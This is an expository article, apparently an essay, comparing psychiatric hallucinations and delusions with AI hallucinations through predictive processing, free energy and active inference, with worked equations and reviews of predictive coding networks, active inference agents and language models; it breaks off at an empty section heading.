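# Predictive processing and active inference as a common account of AI failures and psychiatric symptoms

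## Prediction, error, precision and belief updating

Predictive processing is a family of theories in neuroscience, psychology and philosophy about how the mind interprets its input. According to these theories, the brain has a model of what is probably out there, uses it to predict sensory input, and corrects the model when the prediction is wrong. Psychiatrists use this idea to explain why some people hear voices when nobody is speaking. Some researchers now also apply it to machines, such as a speech recogniser that transcribes words nobody said or a language model that makes up a fact. The strongest claim is that the same set of equations describes both the person and the machine. Evaluating that claim requires some mathematics, most of it no harder than a weighted average.

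A hallucination in a person is a perception without a matching stimulus, whereas in AI the word means output that neither the input nor the facts support. The shared word is therefore not evidence of a shared cause. A confabulation is a false memory or statement that a person produces to fill a gap, without intent to deceive. A delusion is a false belief that someone holds with conviction despite contrary evidence. *Perceptual multistability* (Safavi, Rolland and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people with psychiatric conditions see ambiguous images, adds that the belief must be out of keeping with the person's culture and background.

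### One belief and one observation

Manjaly and Iglesias (2020) point out in *A Computational Theory of Mindfulness Based Cognitive Therapy* that different objects can cast the same image on the retina if the light or the viewing angle changes. The brain therefore has to infer a cause from an effect that several causes could explain. To do this, it needs a generative model, which describes how hidden causes produce observations, and a prior, which is what it believes before it takes in the present evidence. "Belief" here means a probability distribution over the possible values of some quantity, which the person who has it may be unable to put into words.

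Let $x$ be the loudness of a voice, on a scale where 0 is silence and 10 is clear speech. (This example ignores the fact that real loudness cannot fall below silence.) Suppose the prior is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with its peak at $m$. A narrower curve represents a firmer belief. Precision measures this firmness, and for a Gaussian it is one divided by the variance. The prior has precision $\pi_p$. The ear then provides a noisy reading $s$, with precision $\pi_s$.

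Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief on new evidence, multiplies two things for every candidate value of $x$: how probable that value was beforehand, and how probable the reading $s$ would be if that value were the true one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Apart from constants, the sum is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\pi_p\,(x-m)^2 \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\pi_s\,(s-x)^2 .$$

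The best estimate is the $x$ at which this expression peaks. At the peak the slope is zero, so $\pi_s(s-x)=\pi_p(x-m)$, and solving for $x$ gives the update:

$$\text{new mean} \;=\; m \;+\; \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_p+\pi_s}\,(s-m).$$

Safavi and colleagues give the same rule with variances in place of precisions. Each part of the verbal theory corresponds to a part of the rule. The subtraction $s-m$ is the comparator, which compares the prediction with the input, and its result is the prediction error. The fraction in front is the gain, which depends on the two precisions and determines how much the error is scaled. Adding the scaled error to the old mean is the belief update.

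Suppose the prior mean is 0 and the reading is 10. With a prior precision of 4 and a sensory precision of 1, the gain is one fifth and the new belief is 2. If the precisions are swapped, the gain rises to four fifths and the new belief is 8. The prior mean and the reading are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the precisions.

Suppose instead that the system expects a clear voice (a prior mean of 10) and the ear registers silence (a reading of 0). With the prior again at precision 4 and the ear at 1, the estimate is 8, which is close to "clear speech" even though no sound arrived. The psychiatric account has the same basic structure. Shaw, Sumner and Berndt (2026), in *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry*, write that hallucinations and delusions in psychosis may come from too much weight on prior beliefs, or from too little on sensory evidence, though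 which precision is abnormal remains in dispute.

An overly precise prior and imprecise sensory evidence can produce the same estimate, because the gain depends only on the ratio of the two precisions. If both precisions are 1, the estimate in the silent room is 5. Raising the prior precision to 4 moves the estimate to 8, and so does lowering the sensory precision to a quarter. Someone who sees only the estimate cannot tell which change produced it. The precision of the new belief does differ, because it is the sum of the other two precisions, which is 5 in the first case and 1.25 in the second. Asking people how sure they are may not measure this precision. Shaw and colleagues warn that precision in this sense is an estimate inside the generative model, and differs from the confidence a person reports about a decision.

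Experimenters can nonetheless quantify the weighting. In *Apathy Is Associated With Reduced Precision of Prior Beliefs About Action Outcomes*, people had to get a ball to a target and then estimate where it had ended up. The analysis assumed that people expected to hit the centre of the target, so it treated the target as the mean of the prior and the ball's true final position as the mean of the sensory evidence. The more an estimate was pulled from the true position towards the target, the more precise the prior was taken to be. More apathetic people had less precise priors. However, someone who expected to miss would have a different prior mean, which this calculation could mistake for a less precise prior.

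### Predictive coding

The formula gives its answer in one step because everything in it is linear and Gaussian, which is not true of most real inference. *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning* (Bogacz, 2017) describes a simple animal that judges the size of a piece of food from the light it reflects. The light is proportional to the food's area, so a piece of size $v$ reflects a light level of about $v^2$. The animal expects a size of 3, with variance 1, and its single receptor registers a light level of 2, also with variance 1. The exact posterior, the belief after the evidence, is no longer Gaussian, and computing it involves an integral that a small nervous system could hardly perform.

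The animal can still find the most probable size by repeatedly adjusting its guess a little in whichever direction reduces the weighted errors. A guess of 3 predicts a light level of 9, far above the 2 that arrived, so the first adjustment is large. In steps of one hundredth of a time unit, the guess falls from 3 to 2.58, then to 2.34, and settles at about 1.6. The light alone would have given an estimate of 1.4, the square root of 2. With equal precisions, the linear formula would have put the estimate halfway between expectation and evidence. Here it is much nearer the evidence, because a small change in size makes a large change in light. The weighted average in the previous example is a special case, and in a non-linear system the estimate can be closer to the evidence or to the expectation for reasons unrelated to the two precisions.

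The step-by-step method also works on the simple case. The guess moves at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \pi_s(s-x) - \pi_p(x-m),$$

so that one error pulls it towards the reading and the other holds it near the prior. With a prior of 0, a reading of 10 and precisions of 4 and 1, the pull at $x=2$ is $1\times 8$ one way and $4\times 2$ the other. The two cancel, and the guess stops at the value that the formula gave.

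Predictive coding stacks many such steps in layers. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below and receives back only what it failed to predict. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Predictive Coding*, trace the idea partly to engineering, where early video compression saved bandwidth by sending only the difference between one frame and the next. In the brain version, they stress, only prediction errors travel up the hierarchy, never the raw sensory signal. Each layer's belief is a compromise between the prediction from above and the error from below.

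In a hierarchy of beliefs, the effect of changing a precision depends on where the change occurs. Suppose two beliefs form a chain, the lower one about a sound and the upper one about the situation that produces it, with a fixed expectation of 0 at the top and a reading of 10 at the bottom. If all the precisions are equal, the lower belief settles at 6.7 and the upper at 3.3, each halfway between its neighbours. If the precision of the link between the two beliefs is cut to a tenth, the lower belief moves to 9.2, close to the reading, while the upper one falls to 0.8. The system then perceives the sound almost correctly but barely updates its belief about what produced it. Changing a precision elsewhere in the chain can distort the perception itself. The theory can therefore offer separate explanations for hallucinations and delusions using the same few parts, but attributing a symptom to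 "abnormal precision" explains little without specifying which precision and at which level.

Precisions can also be learned. In the scheme that Bogacz describes, the variance assigned to a source stops changing, on average, when it matches the average squared error that the source produces. Sources with smaller errors therefore gain influence over those with larger ones. *Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the brain equations, including this rule for precision, to mixture-of-experts networks, in which a routing component passes each piece of input to a few of many specialised sub-networks.

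Predictive coding gained its standing as a theory of the cortex by explaining a puzzle about vision. Some cells in the visual cortex fire when a bar ends just outside the patch of the visual field they respond to, but not when the bar continues. A cell that only detected features in its own patch could not do this, because it would have no information about what lies beyond. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a small network with prediction and error units, and its error units reproduced the effect, as Millidge and colleagues recount. The higher layer predicts that the bar will continue, and the error units respond when it does not.

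Researchers have since proposed which neurons carry predictions and which carry errors. According to Shaw and colleagues, cells in the deep layers of the cortex plausibly carry predictions down, and cells in the superficial layers carry errors up. They describe a brain-imaging study in which people with schizophrenia had weaker connections running back from frontal to visual cortex than healthy people had, and in which those connections failed to strengthen when the stimuli became predictable. Testing the theory requires findings like this, which link its equations to something measurable in patients. But this finding does not settle much by itself, because weaker downward connections are not an obvious sign of predictions that are too strong.

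*Brain-inspired Computational Intelligence via Predictive Coding* (2023) uses the term "predictive coding" in a stricter sense, only for algorithms that work on a hierarchy of Gaussian beliefs and fit their model to the evidence by minimising a quantity called variational free energy. In this sense, a system can make very good predictions without doing predictive coding.

### Free energy and surprise

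Variational free energy addresses the difficulty of computing surprise, the standard measure of how improbable an observation is. Surprise is $-\ln p(o)$, where $p(o)$ is the probability of the observation $o$ under the system's model of its world. It is zero for an observation that was certain and rises as the probability falls, so a system with a good model should seldom encounter high surprise. To compute $p(o)$, the system would have to add up the probability of the observation under every possible hidden cause, which is infeasible for anything as complex as a visual scene.

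The way round it is to work with an approximate belief about the causes, $q(x)$, and compute

$$F \;=\; \mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln q(x) - \ln p(o,x)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q$ means the average over causes, weighted by $q$. Both terms are available to the system, because it holds the belief $q$ and the generative model $p(o,x)$. Replacing $p(o,x)$ with $p(x\mid o)\,p(o)$ shows what $F$ amounts to:

$$F \;=\; -\ln p(o) \;+\; D\big[q(x)\,\|\,p(x\mid o)\big].$$

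The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the belief $q$ is from the correct posterior. It is never negative, so free energy is never smaller than surprise. The two are equal when $q$ equals that posterior.

Suppose someone alone at night hears a murmur, and only two causes are possible. A speaker outside has a prior probability of 0.1 and would produce such a sound with probability 0.8. The wind has a prior probability of 0.9 and would produce it with probability 0.2. The total probability of the sound is therefore 0.26, and the surprise is 1.35. The correct posterior probability of a speaker is 0.31, and a listener with that belief has a free energy $F$ of 1.35 too. Free energy is higher for a listener who thinks the two causes equally likely (1.43) and for one who is 90 per cent sure of a speaker (2.12). A listener can therefore improve the belief by lowering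 $F$, without calculating the surprise.

$F$ can also be written as the distance of the belief from the prior minus the accuracy with which the belief accounts for the observation. *From Representation to Enactment* (2025), which applies the framework to the mind of a translator, gives this form. Minimising free energy thus means explaining the observation while moving as little as possible from the prior belief. With Gaussian beliefs, this amounts to minimising the sum of squared prediction errors, each multiplied by its precision. In the example with a prior of 0 and a reading of 10, half that sum is 50 if the belief stays at 0 and 200 if it jumps to 10. It is lowest, at 40, when the belief is 2. The update rule, predictive coding and free energy agree because in this case they are the same calculation. Free energy here is not a physical energy, although *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical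 Function* (2021) notes that its definition resembles the one in physics.

Which belief has the lowest free energy depends on the listener's generative model. If the model assigned a prior probability of 0.9 to someone speaking, the belief in a voice would have the lowest free energy. A system can therefore minimise free energy perfectly and still be wrong about the world.

### Active inference

Active inference is the theory that perception and action both reduce free energy, perception by revising beliefs and action by changing sensory input to match them. If the belief is 0 and the reading is 10, perception moves the belief towards 10 and action moves the reading towards 0. On this theory, someone who reaches for a cup predicts the sensations of an outstretched arm, and the muscles remove the error by making the prediction true. But signals from the body initially indicate that the arm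 is still, and at full precision they would revise the belief before the arm moved. The system therefore has to lower the precision of these signals while it acts.

Choosing between plans needs a further quantity, because the observations a plan will lead to have not yet arrived. Expected free energy fills this role. For a plan $\pi$ (here a policy, or sequence of actions, and no longer a precision), *From Representation to Enactment* gives it as

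$$G(\pi) = \sum_\tau \mathbb{E}_{q(o_\tau,s_\tau\mid\pi)}\big[\ln q(s_\tau\mid\pi) - \ln P(o_\tau,s_\tau)\big],$$

in which $s_\tau$ stands for the hidden state of the world at a future time $\tau$ and $o_\tau$ for the observation then. It resembles the earlier formula, except that it averages over observations the agent merely predicts. One can split it into risk, the gap between the outcomes the agent predicts and those it prefers, and ambiguity, the uncertainty about what it would observe in each state. The person who heard a murmur can go to the window. Looking out may bring nothing pleasant, but it has low ambiguity, since a speaker and an empty street look quite different.

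Active inference treats preferences as prior expectations, so an agent that wants to be warm expects to find itself warm. Safavi and colleagues show how this works for binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and perception flips between them. If one picture comes with a reward, people see it for longer. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, treats the flip as a choice that earns a reward. In active inference, the rewarded picture lowers the risk term, so the agent selects policies that favour seeing it. Both accounts fit this result, and results like it give little reason to prefer one over the other.

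Writers often conflate the free energy principle, predictive coding, active inference and predictive processing. According to the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, any system that keeps itself in existence will behave as if it were minimising free energy. This is the most general of the four ideas, and its proponents treat it as a mathematical principle that no experiment could refute. Predictive coding is a hypothesis about how a brain carries out the minimisation, and it could be false. Finding that the cortex has no neurons that carry prediction errors would undermine predictive coding but not the principle. Active inference extends the scheme to action, and becomes testable once someone specifies a particular generative model and compares it with behaviour. *Predictive Processing in Cognitive Robotics* (2021) uses "predictive processing" as a name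 for the whole family, with the free energy principle as its mathematical framework. When an article claims that a psychiatric symptom and a software fault have the same explanation, it matters which of the four that explanation is. If both merely fit the free energy principle, the resemblance is weak, because the principle is broad enough to cover almost anything.

### What machine learning shares with the theory

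Part of the overlap with AI is exact. To train a language model, developers show it a stretch of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to raise the probability it gives to the token (a word or piece of a word) that really came next. Over a text of $T$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_T$, the quantity that training reduces is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

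This is average surprise in the sense given above. The surprise is 0.69 if the model gave the true next token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave that token a probability of one in a hundred. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) defines a robot's free energy as a bound on the surprise of its next observation, given all its earlier observations and actions. If the observations are tokens and there are no actions, that surprise is the quantity language models are trained to reduce.

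The language model can compute surprise directly, without the bound, because its vocabulary is finite and it can calculate the probability of every candidate for the next token. Its training objective includes no separate belief about hidden causes.

A variational autoencoder is a generative model that learns to compress data such as images into a short hidden code and to rebuild them from that code. Like the brain in Friston's theory, it faces a sum over hidden causes that is too large to compute, and its designers solve the problem in the same way. Machine-learning researchers maximise a quantity called the evidence lower bound, which Millidge and colleagues note is free energy with the sign reversed. The quantities match because both fields drew on the same statistical methods from the 1990s.

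Some models are now used in both psychiatry and AI research. One is the hierarchical Gaussian filter, a chain of Gaussian beliefs in which higher levels track how quickly the lower ones are changing. Researchers fit it to the choices of patients, including people with schizophrenia, to estimate how they revise their beliefs. *Closed-form predictive coding via hierarchical Gaussian filters* (2026) uses it for predictive coding in artificial networks.

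Minimising surprise and correcting an estimate by a fraction of the error are both too common to explain hallucinations or other symptoms on their own. Fitting a straight line by least squares also minimises surprise, if the noise is Gaussian. The Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for tracking moving objects, and much of reinforcement learning also add a fraction of the error to the old estimate. The psychiatric theory is distinctive in claiming that this fraction comes from estimated precisions, which can be wrong. The same explanation applies to a machine only if something inside it functions as a precision, and if changing it changes the error in the way the formula predicts.

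Language models also differ from brains in timing, because they compute their errors against real text during training. When a model answers a question, its weights usually stay fixed, and each token it produces becomes part of its input. No outside signal contradicts it at each step unless a user or a tool supplies one. Surprise also depends on the training text, so a well-trained model will find a false sentence unsurprising if the sentence is common in that text or has the form that true sentences usually take. The objective that brains and language models share does not determine how either fails, and it does not make a language model an active inference agent. Whether it is one is a separate and contested question.

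### Goal, algorithm and physical implementation

*Computational Psychiatry for Computers* (Schulz and Dayan, 2020) suggests applying the methods of computational psychiatry, which explains mental illness through models of inference and decision, to artificial systems. It argues that people and machines both have to act in a complicated, changing world that they know only in part, and that acting perfectly would take more computation than any system has. Both must therefore use shortcuts, which work in most situations but fail in some.

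Schulz and Dayan sort the failures using the vision scientist David Marr's three levels for describing an information-processing system: the problem it solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. At the level of the problem, a system may pursue the wrong goal, like the imaginary AI in Nick Bostrom's thought experiment that turns the earth into paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible. It may also have adapted to the wrong environment, as in two of Schulz and Dayan's examples. In an experiment, chicks faced a cup of food that retreated at twice their speed when they approached and came to them when they backed away, so their built-in tendency to walk towards food kept them from reaching it. A language program had learned from examples in which a negated sentence usually had one additional word, "not", and it then treated sentences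 with any extra word as negations. In predictive processing terms, the chicks and the program each had a strong prior that was right in the environment where it formed.

At the algorithmic level, failures occur when an agent tackles the right problem with a poor method. An agent that has learned the value of its actions by habit keeps repeating them after the rewards stop. One that plans ahead with a model adapts at once, but planning is slow and uses a lot of memory. Psychiatric researchers have linked several disorders to overuse of one system or the other, and an artificial agent that combines the two could develop the same imbalance. Schulz and Dayan concede that people and machines differ most in their physical implementation. Brains survive the loss of many of their parts, while computers are fragile but make mistakes faster and on a far larger scale.

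Schulz and Dayan's argument is persuasive about goals and environments. It builds on Bayesian decision theory, the general account of choosing well under uncertainty, and does not depend on free energy. If two systems face the same hard problem, both will make errors, but not necessarily the same errors by the same route. The paper offers illustrations on this point but no experiments. Schulz and Dayan also call computational psychiatry a field in its earliest days, and they leave out emotions, which are much of what brings people to a psychiatrist.

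Even within human psychiatry, different algorithms can explain the same symptom. Safavi and colleagues describe an alternative to predictive coding called circular inference, which does not use prediction errors. Layers of the brain exchange beliefs directly, and each must subtract its own earlier messages from what it receives. If the subtraction is incomplete, the same evidence is counted more than once. For example, a sound that doubles the odds that someone is speaking will multiply them by eight if it is counted three times. The result is a confident false perception, much like the one that mis-set precision produces, but the cause is that evidence is counted repeatedly rather than weighted wrongly. If two accounts of the same patient can differ this much, a likeness between a patient's symptom and a machine's output is very weak evidence about the algorithm behind either.

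The levels do constrain one another. *Computational Psychiatry* points out that some calculations are too laborious for neurons, so the brain must approximate, and the places where a system breaks down are clues to the approximation it uses. For the comparison with machines, this suggests studying how a symptom responds when conditions change. If a speech recogniser invents words because its expectations outweigh a weak signal, a clearer signal should reduce the inventions by roughly the amount predicted from the gain. The same test is available for people who hear voices. In a machine, researchers can also alter a suspected component and run the identical recording again, although Schulz and Dayan caution that a function spread over millions of weights is very hard to correct by editing the weights.

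## Which AI systems fit the framework

Some AI systems carry out the calculations of predictive coding or active inference. Language models do not, but their training reduces surprise, the quantity that free energy bounds. Other systems are linked to the theory only because researchers have described their behaviour in its vocabulary. These differences matter for the comparison with psychiatry. To test whether changing one term of an equation produces a symptom, a researcher needs a system that computes the equation, and a system linked to the theory only by vocabulary may have no such term to change.

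### Predictive coding networks

A predictive coding network is a neural network that learns by reducing the prediction errors between neighbouring layers. Most neural networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the output error by passing error information back through every layer. Brains probably cannot do this, because each connection would need information about distant connections. In a predictive coding network, each weight's update depends only on the activity of adjacent layers.

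Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026), in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, set out the usual procedure. The network has an energy,

$$F=\tfrac12\sum_{\ell}\big\|z_\ell-\phi(W_\ell z_{\ell-1})\big\|^2,$$

where $z_\ell$ is the activity of layer $\ell$, $W_\ell$ contains the weights leading into it, and $\phi$ is a simple function applied to each unit. Each term in the sum is a squared prediction error, the gap between a layer's activity and what the layer before it predicts. To train the network on an example, the experimenter fixes the first layer to the input and the last layer to the correct answer. The activities in between then adjust until the energy stops falling. Only after that do the weights change, in whichever direction lowers the energy further, and the procedure starts again with new examples.

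In a simple example, a chain of three units has both weights equal to 1, and $\phi$ leaves its input unchanged. Given an input of 1, the network outputs 1, but the correct answer is 3. When the experimenter holds the output at 3, the middle unit settles at 2, halfway between the 1 predicted from the input and the 3 that would produce the right answer. Both errors are now 1. Each weight then grows by the product of its error, the activity feeding into it and the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 1.1 and 1.2, and the network's output for the same input rises from 1 to 1.32.

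Backpropagation would have raised both weights to 1.2, so the two methods differ in this tiny network. Innocenti and colleagues proved that in linear networks the difference disappears as the network becomes much wider than it is deep. They saw the same pattern in non-linear networks, including a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. But their runs lasted only 100 training steps, partly because the activities in the deepest networks needed up to 100,000 steps to settle. If the result holds in longer training, a wide network trained by predictive coding will be almost the same as one trained by backpropagation, so there is no reason to expect it to make different mistakes.

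Depth has been the main obstacle to scaling these networks up. *μPC* (Innocenti, Achour and Buckley, 2025) traces this to two problems. In deeper networks, the activities take much longer to settle, and signals tend to fade or explode as they pass from layer to layer. Rescaling the layers solved only the second problem, but that was enough to train networks of up to 128 layers on easy tasks, recognising handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing.

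Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, trained a 10-layer network on a much harder task, classifying photographs from ImageNet, which has 1.28 million in 1,000 categories. They nudged the output slightly towards the correct answer, then slightly away, rather than fixing it to that answer. They then changed the weights according to the difference between the two states the network settled into. The correct category was missing from the network's five best guesses for 13.2 per cent of test images, against 12.2 per cent for the same network trained by backpropagation. AlexNet, which made deep learning famous in 2012, had an error of 15.3 per cent.

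These networks lack two things that the psychiatric theory needs. First, their energy contains no precisions, which amounts to fixing every precision at one. Researchers would have to add precisions before they could imitate a symptom in such a network. Second, the image classifiers use prediction errors only during training, when the experimenter pulls the output towards the correct answer. At test time nobody supplies an answer, so every activity can match its prediction exactly. Kerjan and colleagues note that the network then behaves like an ordinary one that passes signals once from input to output.

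A network with a loop has to settle before it can give an answer. Salvatori and Forasassi (2026), in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, joined the last hidden layer of a shallow network to the first, so that a few layers can do the work of many if the activities circulate for long enough. One version, with 105,000 parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), solved 85.7 per cent of a set of hard Sudoku puzzles. It solved 99.3 per cent when the program ran it on 1,024 versions of each puzzle, with the digits relabelled, and kept the most confident answer. A larger but simpler version took longer to settle when a puzzle required a longer chain of deduction.

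Salvatori and Forasassi also trained a looped transformer on text. With 8.7 million parameters and a context of 128 tokens, it was tiny by current standards. It reached a perplexity of 111 on a collection of Wikipedia articles, compared with 113 for the same network trained with a conventional gradient. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the average surprise, so at 111 the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 111 equally likely tokens. Language models can therefore be trained with predictive coding, although those in general use are not.

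### Active inference agents

*Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) lists three parts that an active inference agent needs. A preference prior specifies which states the agent prefers to be in. A forward model predicts how the environment will change if the agent takes a given action, and an observation model predicts what the agent's sensors would register in each state. The agent simulates the futures that could follow each action, scores them by expected free energy and picks an action with a low score. It then reads its sensors, updates its beliefs and chooses again.

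Researchers have often built such agents for small problems, including simulated ones that they damage on purpose to reproduce a symptom. *AXIOM* (2025) describes a more general agent, which learns simple video games from pixels. The agent assigns each pixel to an object and sorts the objects into types by colour and shape. It treats each object's movement as one of a set of simple patterns, such as falling or bouncing, and learns which pattern and which reward follow when objects come close together. After every frame it updates these beliefs, adding a new pattern if none of the existing ones explains what happened. To choose an action, it simulates possible futures and adds up the reward and information it expects to gain.

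The researchers gave the agent 10,000 steps in each of ten games and compared it with two strong reinforcement learning systems. It scored higher than both in six games, tied with the better one in two and did worse than both in two. (The paper's table of results contradicts the statement in its text that the agent was never behind.) The agent had at most 1.6 million parameters, while the other systems had 6.5 million and 420 million. But its designers had built in the assumption that the world consists of objects moving in simple ways, which was true of these games. When they changed the objects' colours halfway through one game, the agent treated the recoloured objects as new types, and its score dipped while it relearned how they behaved.

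*AXIOM* also tests the idea that sets active inference apart from plain reward-seeking, that an agent should value information as well as reward. Without the information term, the agent's average score was higher in eight of the ten games, although some of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The term helped in a game called Bounce, but in others it drew the agent towards informative places that lowered its score. The agent's efficiency therefore seems to come mainly from its model of objects, and much less from using expected free energy to choose actions.

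*Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* (Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) reports that a robot controller based on active inference outperformed the best existing methods on three long tasks that involve moving objects. One active inference model chooses among skills such as picking up an object, and another controls the robot's body. However, *Distributional Active Inference* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2026) says that active inference had so far brought no major practical gains to the best reinforcement learning methods, and that attempts to use it had mostly rediscovered known methods of exploration.

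Akgül and colleagues propose an algorithm that is a borderline case for this group. They derive it from the objective of active inference but remove the need to learn a model of how the environment changes, which is one of the three parts that Murray-Smith and colleagues list. On seven tasks with simulated soft robots, its average rank for learning speed was 1.5, where 1 is best, compared with 2.0 for the same algorithm without the active inference component.

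A training method for language models is even closer to the boundary. *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (2026) presents its reward as an approximation to expected free energy, on two added assumptions. The formula resembles that of active inference, but several of its symbols stand for different things. The "observations" are answers the model itself generated, so nothing from the outside world enters the loop. The "precision" is a number between 0 and 1, whereas precision in active inference is one divided by a variance, which can be any positive number.

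### Language models as atypical agents

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) makes the main case for including ordinary language models. It argues that a language model is an active inference agent with one part missing, and opposes the common view that these models only predict text passively.

Kulveit and colleagues treat the trained network as the generative model and the training text as its observations. They liken training to perception, because the model predicts a piece of text, receives the real text and changes to reduce the error. In active inference, a boundary called a Markov blanket separates an agent from its surroundings. It consists of the states through which the world affects the agent and those through which the agent affects the world. Kulveit and colleagues place a model's outputs in the second group, as actions. These outputs affect the world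 when people publish generated text on web pages, carry out a chatbot's plans, feed its output into other software or pick up ideas from it. Some of the effects end up in public text, which developers may use to train later models.

Language models lack a fast route back from action to perception. An animal perceives the effects of its movements almost at once. In 2023, developers trained a new generation of a model about once a year, and most of the effects of one model's outputs never reached the training of the next. Kulveit and colleagues consider this the main difference between language models and ordinary active inference agents.

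Training a language model is only loosely comparable to perception. The agent in *AXIOM* tracks where objects are now and also learns how objects behave in general, and training is closer to the general learning. The nearest thing a language model has to tracking the present situation is the way its output changes as more text enters its context, which can happen within seconds and without changing the weights. Language models therefore had a fast form of perception even in 2023, although its input was mostly what users typed.

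Kulveit and colleagues use their account to explain why language models state falsehoods. On one view of the brain, perception is a kind of hallucination that the senses keep in check. A person senses one place at one time, so the corrections all concern the same world. A language model's training text is not tied to one place and time. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to other speakers in another year. A listener who heard that a woman had drawn her sword and shouted about heretics would not know whether this was history, fantasy or someone playing a video game. A brain that had learned only from such conversations would find fictional worlds as real as current events.

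The argument can take a mathematical form. If $c$ stands for the setting that a text might come from, the best prediction for the next word $w$ is an average over settings:

$$p(w\mid \text{text})=\sum_c p(c\mid \text{text})\,p(w\mid c,\text{text}).$$

Suppose a passage is equally likely to come from a history book or a novel, and that the probability that the name of an invented battle comes next is 0.2 if it is from the novel and zero if it is from the history book. A perfect predictor would give the invented name a probability of 0.1. If a heading made it 95 per cent certain that the text was history, that probability would fall to 0.01. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest giving models training documents in a more orderly way, with a more stable context. They offer no experiment showing that this would reduce hallucinations.

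Their explanation suits cases in which a model slips into fiction or describes an outdated state of affairs. It is less convincing when the setting is clear, for example when a lawyer asks for a real court case and the model invents one. It also differs greatly from the usual psychiatric explanation of hallucinations, in which a prior is too precise relative to sensory evidence. In their explanation, the model's belief about the setting is too imprecise, spreading probability over settings that a person would rule out. Both explanations use the language of prediction, but they would call for opposite corrections to the prior.

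### The objection from grounding

The neuroscientist Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues, who compared generative AI with active inference before Kulveit and colleagues did, argue that AI systems and organisms both rely on generative models but acquire them in fundamentally different ways. Organisms acquire theirs by acting on the world for a purpose and predicting what will follow. In their view, this roots the meaning of words in sensing and moving and gives organisms a sense that things matter, both of which a model that learns from text lacks. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the difference may be less fundamental, and could mostly disappear once feedback between a model's actions and its observations becomes tighter.

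This reply answers only part of the objection. Tighter feedback would let a model learn from the results of its actions, but it would not by itself make those results matter to the model. An animal has to keep its temperature and energy within limits or die, and a language model has no obvious equivalent. The agent in *AXIOM* has no such needs either, and its designers decided what counts as a reward, but it still runs the equations of active inference. A system can therefore be an active inference agent without having anything at stake, though having something at stake may be necessary for meaning in Pezzulo's sense.

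*Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026) raises a more practical form of the objection while discussing how to simulate people reading charts. It argues that language models have no grounded model of human perception, that they do not face limits such as the effort of an eye movement, and that researchers cannot reliably fit them to a particular person's recorded eye movements. An active inference model has parameters for such things. Researchers in psychiatry estimate such parameters from a patient's behaviour, but a language model may produce text like a patient's without providing a number to compare with those estimates.

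### How much of the loop has closed

Since 2023, developers have connected language models to tools. *From Language to Action* (2025) describes models that observe their environment, make decisions and act. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, treats tools as the main link between a model's reasoning and the outside world. Its examples range from a calculator to a desktop computer.

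Within a single context, AI agents now largely have the loop between action and perception that Kulveit and colleagues found missing. An agent fixing a program can change a line, run the tests and read the report, which enters its context and influences what it does next. The agent therefore perceives the result of its own action, usually within seconds. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated this, counting web search and learning from context as minimal ways of closing the loop.

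A model in a closed loop does not necessarily work by active inference. Engineers design it to continue a text, which in this case includes a test report. They do not build in a step that subtracts the expected report from the real one, or a precision that determines how much the difference counts. Training may have produced an equivalent in the weights, but only studying the network's internal workings could establish that.

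The slower loop, in which a model's actions after deployment change its weights, has mostly not closed. Kulveit and colleagues expected it to close in three possible ways. Generated text could reach the web and then the training data of a later model, developers could use conversations with a chatbot to fine-tune its next version, or a model could learn continuously from what users say to it. The first two would update the weights in batches, some time after the model acts. The third would be the most like an animal's learning, but a deployed model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights in response to the results of its own actions, but usually before release and on tasks that the developers have chosen.

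### The predicted drive to change the world

Kulveit and colleagues predict that if the loop closed fully, models would become more aware of themselves. They imagine a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras and could find out which figure on the screens is their own body by waving a hand. They also predict that models would learn to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody intended to make them more like agents. They derive this from the theory and do not test it.

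The second prediction has a problem. Suppose a chatbot can end its answers with either a yes-or-no question or an open one. Replies to yes-or-no questions are easier to predict. If developers train the model on recorded conversations by the usual method, it will get better at predicting both kinds of reply, but training won't push it to ask more yes-or-no questions, because the method treats the recorded text as given and assigns no credit to the earlier output that made a reply predictable. If developers instead rewarded the model for low surprise over the rest of the conversation, it would learn to ask yes-or-no questions. A drive to make the world predictable therefore requires a training signal that covers the consequences of outputs, and feeding the outputs back as data does not provide one.

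Reinforcement learning takes consequences into account, but it usually rewards success at a task, not predictability. Today's agents edit files, send messages and alter websites, but an instruction or a learned reward is enough to explain these actions, so they are weak evidence for the drive towards predictability that Kulveit and colleagues expect. An agent that steered towards predictable outcomes when it gained nothing else by doing so would be better evidence. However, active inference does not always predict such behaviour, because an agent that values information will sometimes seek situations it cannot yet predict.

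### Systems that share only the vocabulary

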